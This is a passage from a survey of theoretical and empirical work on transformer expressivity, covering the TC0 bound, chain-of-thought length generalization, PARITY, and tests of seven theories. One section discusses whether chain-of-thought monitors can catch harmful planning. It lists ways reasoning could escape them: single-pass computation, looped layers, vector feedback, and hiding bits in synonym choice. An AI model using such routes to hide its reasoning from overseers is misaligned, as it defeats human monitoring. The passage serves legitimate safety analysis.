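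The evidence on padding is mixed. Li and colleagues mention an early experiment in which a language model that wrote dots before answering did no better than one that answered directly. He and colleagues cite later work in which filler tokens reproduced some of the gains from chain of thought. Both results fit the theory, since extra workspace can help with tasks that a network can do in parallel.

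Looping layers adds serial computation without generating any text. The logarithmic-depth transformers that track the five cups, for example, repeat a block of layers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that padded transformers gain power from looping much as circuits gain power from depth.

### Chains that work on longer inputs

The Turing machine simulation shows that suitable weights exist. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model could learn such chains from short examples and continue them correctly on longer inputs. It studies an idealized learner that sees all correct chains up to some length and chooses a simple transformer that fits them. Earlier work showed that this learner generalizes to longer inputs on tasks that have a program in C-RASP, the language based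 on counting earlier positions.

Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can generate the chain from a fixed alphabet, the whole task is in TC0, however long the chain is. The program can access the input only through a fixed number of counts and a few of the latest symbols. With *k* counts that each range from 0 to *n*, there are at most (*n* + 1)^*k* combinations, which is polynomial in *n*. The combination determines the rest of the chain, so a TC0 circuit can compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table without generating the chain.

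They extended the limit to everything this learner can generalize, for transformers with absolute position encodings or none. They expect the same for RoPE and ALiBi, two common encodings based on relative position. So chains lose their extra power if they must generalize to any length. For a task outside TC0, though, the theorem guarantees failure only at some sufficiently large test length, so a model might still succeed on inputs twice as long as its training examples.

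The main obstacles are copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of a cell, and simulating a Turing machine involves both. The proposed remedy gives every tape cell its own label, a "signpost token", and records each change as a pair of old and new symbols. Suppose a cell starts with *a*, and the chain records *a*→*b*, *b*→*a* and *a*→*b* next to its label. The symbol *b* was written twice and replaced once, which leaves a count of 1. The symbol *a* was present at the start, then written once and replaced twice, which leaves 0. The network can therefore determine by counting that the cell holds *b*, without locating the latest entry.

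With this format, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine in a way that generalizes, and the chain uses about four tokens per step. But the alphabet must grow with the input, because a longer tape needs more labels. A model with a context window of *N* tokens would need about *N*/2 labels.

To test the idea, Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs up to length 30 and evaluated them on inputs up to length 60. On PARITY, the running-parity chain (1, 1, 0, 1 for the string 1011) failed to generalize, but a chain that starts with "even" and adds the opposite word for each 1 generalized up to length 60. For 1011, this second chain is even, odd, even, odd. The network can produce it by alternating until it has written one token more than the number of 1s, so it never has to find the input symbol for the current step.

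For swaps of five objects, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved performance further. Using numbers as signposts also generally helped three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, when the prompts included worked examples.

The small-transformer results show what training can produce, but they may overstate the typical outcome. Kraus and colleagues used seven random seeds and several training configurations for each format, then reported the best three runs, chosen partly by accuracy on longer inputs. When they trained on up to 50 swaps, only one run generalized, although they suspected that these networks needed more training.

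### Two inferences about language models

The TC0 bound applies to one forward pass, but a model that writes a chain of thought can make thousands, so the bound does not imply that language models cannot reason. With enough tokens, a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm. Even a single pass can do nontrivial computation, since TC0 includes multiplying and dividing long numbers. If TC0 differs from NC1, a fixed-depth network needs written steps to solve long versions of the five-cups task. The work of Kraus and colleagues gives a reason to distrust chains much longer than those in training, but how far actual models can go is an empirical question.

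A second inference, from AI safety, is that long serial reasoning must appear in readable text, so a monitor could catch harmful planning. This holds only if the reasoning needs more serial steps than one pass provides, written tokens are the only way to add steps, and a reader can understand those tokens.

Some harmful reasoning may be short enough to fit in a single pass. The TC0 bound doesn't rule this out for problems of ordinary size, and with tricks like doubling, a plan that takes many steps to write out might need only a few layers.

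Besides generating tokens, a model can add serial steps by looping its layers or by feeding vectors instead of words back as input. A model that can run other programs can leave much of the serial work to them, and the chain may then contain only the result.

Readability is the weakest of the three assumptions. If a standard transformer solves a problem that is too serial for one pass, it must do some of the work through its tokens. But He and colleagues note that their theorems don't require the chain to be readable or to reflect the model's actual reasons. The circuit construction writes only 0s and 1s, which mean little to anyone who doesn't know the circuit. Ordinary prose could in principle encode the same bits, for example through the choice between two synonyms.

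Current chains seem more readable than the theory requires. In He and colleagues' experiments on mathematics benchmarks, shuffling the sentences of a chain did no harm, while shuffling its individual tokens was as harmful as erasing it. Intact sentences evidently contained what the models needed to answer. But these experiments only test the step from a finished chain to an answer, and He and colleagues cite other studies in which chains often failed to state the real reasons for an answer.

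## What training finds, and how well the theories predict it

So far, the theorems are mostly about which weights exist rather than which ones training finds. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is relating these theorems to how trained models behave.

### Shortcuts through an automaton

A finite automaton updates its state after each symbol, so the obvious way for a transformer to simulate *T* steps is to use *T* layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that combining the updates in pairs reduces this to about log *T* layers. They called any solution with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut.

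For many automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with *T*. In later slides, Liu and colleagues give the example of a car on a circular road with four places. At each step it either drives one place forward (D) or makes a U-turn (U). One layer can work out the car's direction at each step by counting the U-turns so far and checking whether the count is odd. The next layer adds up the moves, counting each as 1 in the original direction and −1 in the reverse. For the sequence DDDUDDUUD, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the car is back where it started. The five-cups problem doesn't break down into simple parts like these.

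To see whether training finds shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, including one for permutations of five objects. Each example was a sequence of 100 random inputs, labelled with the correct state after every input. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. The training data contained at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so the networks can't have memorized the answers.

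The shortcuts were brittle, though. On PARITY, accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, and it fell sharply on longer strings. This is probably because the network counts the 1s and then uses a table memorized by its feed-forward layers to look up whether the count is odd. Only about one in a thousand random 100-bit strings has more than 65 ones, so the network is trained on few high counts. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, made no errors on these tests, and neither did a transformer trained to write down each state and to favour recent tokens.

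### Errors in one bit of memory

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) reduced the problem to remembering a single bit. Each instruction in their strings (*w* for write, *i* for ignore or *r* for read) is followed by a bit. The bit after a read must repeat the last one written, so "w 0 i 1 i 0 r" continues with 0. A transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can do this perfectly.

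The main model had six layers and 19 million parameters. It trained on 160,000 strings of 512 tokens, in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". Nearly all runs finished with no errors on new strings of this kind. The harder tests used sparse strings, with 98% "ignore" instructions, and dense strings, with 10%. Each test contained about 350,000 reads. The transformers made sporadic errors on these tests, and the error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters and a twentieth of the training made no errors in any of 100 runs.

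Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to eliminate these errors. Strong dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the input vectors during training, cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Larger networks and more data of the same kind helped much less. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by a wide margin, but only 6 of 25 runs trained this way had no errors.

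One cause is that softmax spreads attention too thinly. Suppose the right position scores 5 points higher than every competing position. It then gets *e*⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of each one, which is 94% of the attention with 10 competing positions but only 60% with 100. Dense strings have more competing positions because they contain many earlier writes. In sparse strings, the last write can be hundreds of tokens back, and a head that gives too much weight to position can put most of its attention on the wrong place.

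Liu and colleagues suspect that such glitches explain some cases where language models contradict the text they were given, but they did not test this. In the later slides, they report that GPT-4o got about half of ten flip-flop trials right, no better than guessing, while o1 got about 90% right. Ten trials is a very small sample, and both models are now old.

### Learning a language from the prompt

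Recurrent networks lose their advantage when a model has to work out the automaton from examples in its prompt. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated random automata with up to 12 states and 18 symbols. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the model had to predict every next symbol. The models were tested only on automata they had not seen in training.

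Transformers clearly beat nine other architectures, including LSTMs and state-space models. Most of the others did worse than simple counting methods unless they had a lot of training data. This is surprising because a recurrent network can simulate any finite automaton, and a fixed-depth transformer apparently can't.

This is probably because the transformers didn't reconstruct the automaton. In one eight-layer model, two early layers fetched the preceding symbols, and a head in the fifth layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two. If the prompt ended in *nh*, the head attended to every *X* in *nhX*. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head, after the older n-gram models, which predict the next symbol by counting which symbols previously followed the same few symbols.

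The transformers' predictions fit this explanation. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were closer to those of a model that counts what followed the last two symbols (a distance of 0.21) than to those of the true automaton (0.36), on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. Building n-gram heads into models with 340 million parameters also lowered their perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text by up to 6.7%.

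### Why PARITY is hard to learn

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the trouble with PARITY by its sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function *f* is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length *n*:

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} \#\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\},$$

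where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string *x* with bit *i* flipped. Every flip changes the parity, so PARITY has an average sensitivity of *n*, the highest possible. For MAJORITY, only flips in nearly balanced strings matter. Its average sensitivity is 1.5 at length 4 and about 8 at length 100, where PARITY's is 100.

Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, a tiny random change to its weights will change many of its answers. Averaging over *n* positions shrinks the effect of one bit to about 1/*n*, so the network has to magnify very small differences, which also magnifies small errors in the weights. The weight settings that work are therefore isolated, and training easily misses them. Even a network whose weights are very close to such a setting will fail on long enough strings.

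In their experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, this fragility rose with length for PARITY and was orders of magnitude lower for MAJORITY. But the theorem covers only encoders and very long inputs, and it describes the good settings without analysing how training reaches them. Training does sometimes reach them, as in the 39 runs Hahn and Rofin report that learned PARITY on 25-bit strings.

### Short programs as a predictor

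*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that transformers tend to succeed on inputs longer than those in training when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and RASP-L is a version restricted to what seems easy for a transformer to learn.

As *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) recounts, transformers generalized to longer inputs on counting, sorting and copying strings without repeated symbols, which all have RASP-L programs. They failed on addition, PARITY and copying strings with repeated symbols, which had no known RASP-L programs. Using the conjecture, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* achieved the first strong length generalization on PARITY and addition by transformers trained from scratch. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* also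 improved results on longer inputs by having a network repeat a RASP-L step as many times as the input required.

The restriction to RASP-L matters because Hahn and Rofin found a simple program for PARITY in the original RASP. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. A small transformer might find the program by chance, but a large one starts out mixing many computations chaotically and needs some early improvement to build on.

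### Training on worked steps

Sensitivity also helps explain why step-by-step examples make learning easier. When a model writes out an automaton's states, each new state depends only on the previous state and one input symbol, so each step's sensitivity stays low no matter how long the string is. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, models that wrote out the steps for PARITY showed little fragility even at lengths around 300.

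Hou, Brandfonbrener and Kakade (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, proposed a format for worked steps that suits any algorithm. Each step copies the previous text with a small change, as a Turing machine changes one cell of its tape. Transformers trained on this format generalized to longer inputs on addition, multiplication, a simulation of gradient descent and randomly generated programs. Hou and colleagues took this as a sign that length generalization is possible for any algorithmic task. The limits that Kraus and colleagues later proved for an idealized learner make that look too optimistic, although those limits may matter only at lengths far beyond the ones tested.

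*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training finds the right weights for a one-layer transformer without positional information. The task is a form of state tracking. Each variable's value comes from applying some action to another variable, and the model writes the values one by one. For some kinds of action, including permutations, the model generalizes only to somewhat longer problems, but it can then train on its own chains for those problems and repeat the process. If each round doubled the length, ten rounds would take it from 5 steps to 5,120. The paper proves that enough rounds reach the longest problems the set-up allows, including problems outside TC0. This result is stronger than a proof that the right weights exist, but a one-layer network trained on one artificial task is much simpler than a language model.

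### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether theory predicts what transformers learn. They used each of seven theories to classify up to 19 tasks as easy or hard, and proved new results where the literature had none. The tasks included MAJORITY and PARITY, looking up a symbol by its position, binary addition, nested brackets, *k*-hop induction and questions about graphs.

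The table shows how many predictions agreed with each of the three experiments. The last row is a baseline that predicts that every task is hard.

| Theory | What it counts as easy | New inputs of the same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | star-free languages | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | problems in AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | problems in TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
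| C-RASP | tasks with a program based on counting earlier positions | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | tasks a computing cluster can do in a fixed number of rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | tasks in which few bits and tokens must cross any cut in the input | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | functions whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than *n* | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Baseline | nothing | 11 | 10 | 15 |

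The first experiment trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on up to 65,536 examples of one size, from 8 to 256, and tested it on new examples of the same size. Scores were scaled so that 0% matches the best constant guess and 100% is perfect. A task counted as easy if any of five seeds, with any amount of data, reached 90% at the largest size.

In the second experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position, and counted the result as a success if at least one trained model stayed above 90% at every size. The third experiment tested five pretrained models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on sizes up to 128. The models were given a description of each task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off.

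Predictions that a task would be hard were more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. In the first experiment, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. "Easy" often means only that someone has built suitable weights by hand, or that a loose upper bound doesn't rule the task out. C-RASP did best overall and clearly beat the baseline on the small transformers. No theory beat the baseline on the pretrained models, which succeeded on only two of the 17 tasks.

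A theory can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP all predict that PARITY is hard because their machines can't express it. But the small transformers trained on 65,536 eight-bit strings reached only 49.7% to 59.1% accuracy on those same strings. There are only 256 different eight-bit strings, so a network could have scored 100% by memorizing the answers. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is optimization, as Hahn and Rofin had argued.

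However, the failure depends on the set-up. Hahn and Rofin's successful runs used longer strings, and Liu and colleagues' networks learned PARITY at length 100 when every position had a label, whereas Altabaa and colleagues labelled only the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained small transformers to tell whether a graph contained a given edge. The transformers failed when only the final answer was labelled, but mostly succeeded when the query came first and every edge had its own label.

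Some successes also went against the theories. Transformers learned MAJORITY and generalized to longer strings, although star-free, AC0 and BAPO, which all assume hard attention, class it as hard. C-RASP, by contrast, can count but can't search for a position by its content, so it classes *k*-hop induction as hard even for one hop. Transformers learned one hop at every size, and in 5 of 27 configurations, with the right positional encoding, they also generalized to longer inputs. Two hops worked only at size 8 and three hops never did, though most of the theories class both as easy.

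No single positional encoding worked on every task. For example, one-hop induction needed relative positions, while the only model that succeeded on nested brackets of unlimited depth had no positional encoding. None of the seven theories accounts for these differences.

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a better theory should model attention as soft and able to search by content, and should limit the computation at each position. It should also combine upper and lower bounds and explain which of the possible solutions training finds. Even such a theory might not cover the pretrained models, which failed on MAJORITY and on looking up a symbol at size 128, although far smaller networks had learned both.

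All of this concerns a single pass. Altabaa and colleagues did not test theories of chain of thought, so they switched off reasoning. When they let GPT-5 reason, it solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The main exceptions were binary addition, where it sometimes ran out of tokens, and nested brackets, where the unusual answer format was probably the cause.
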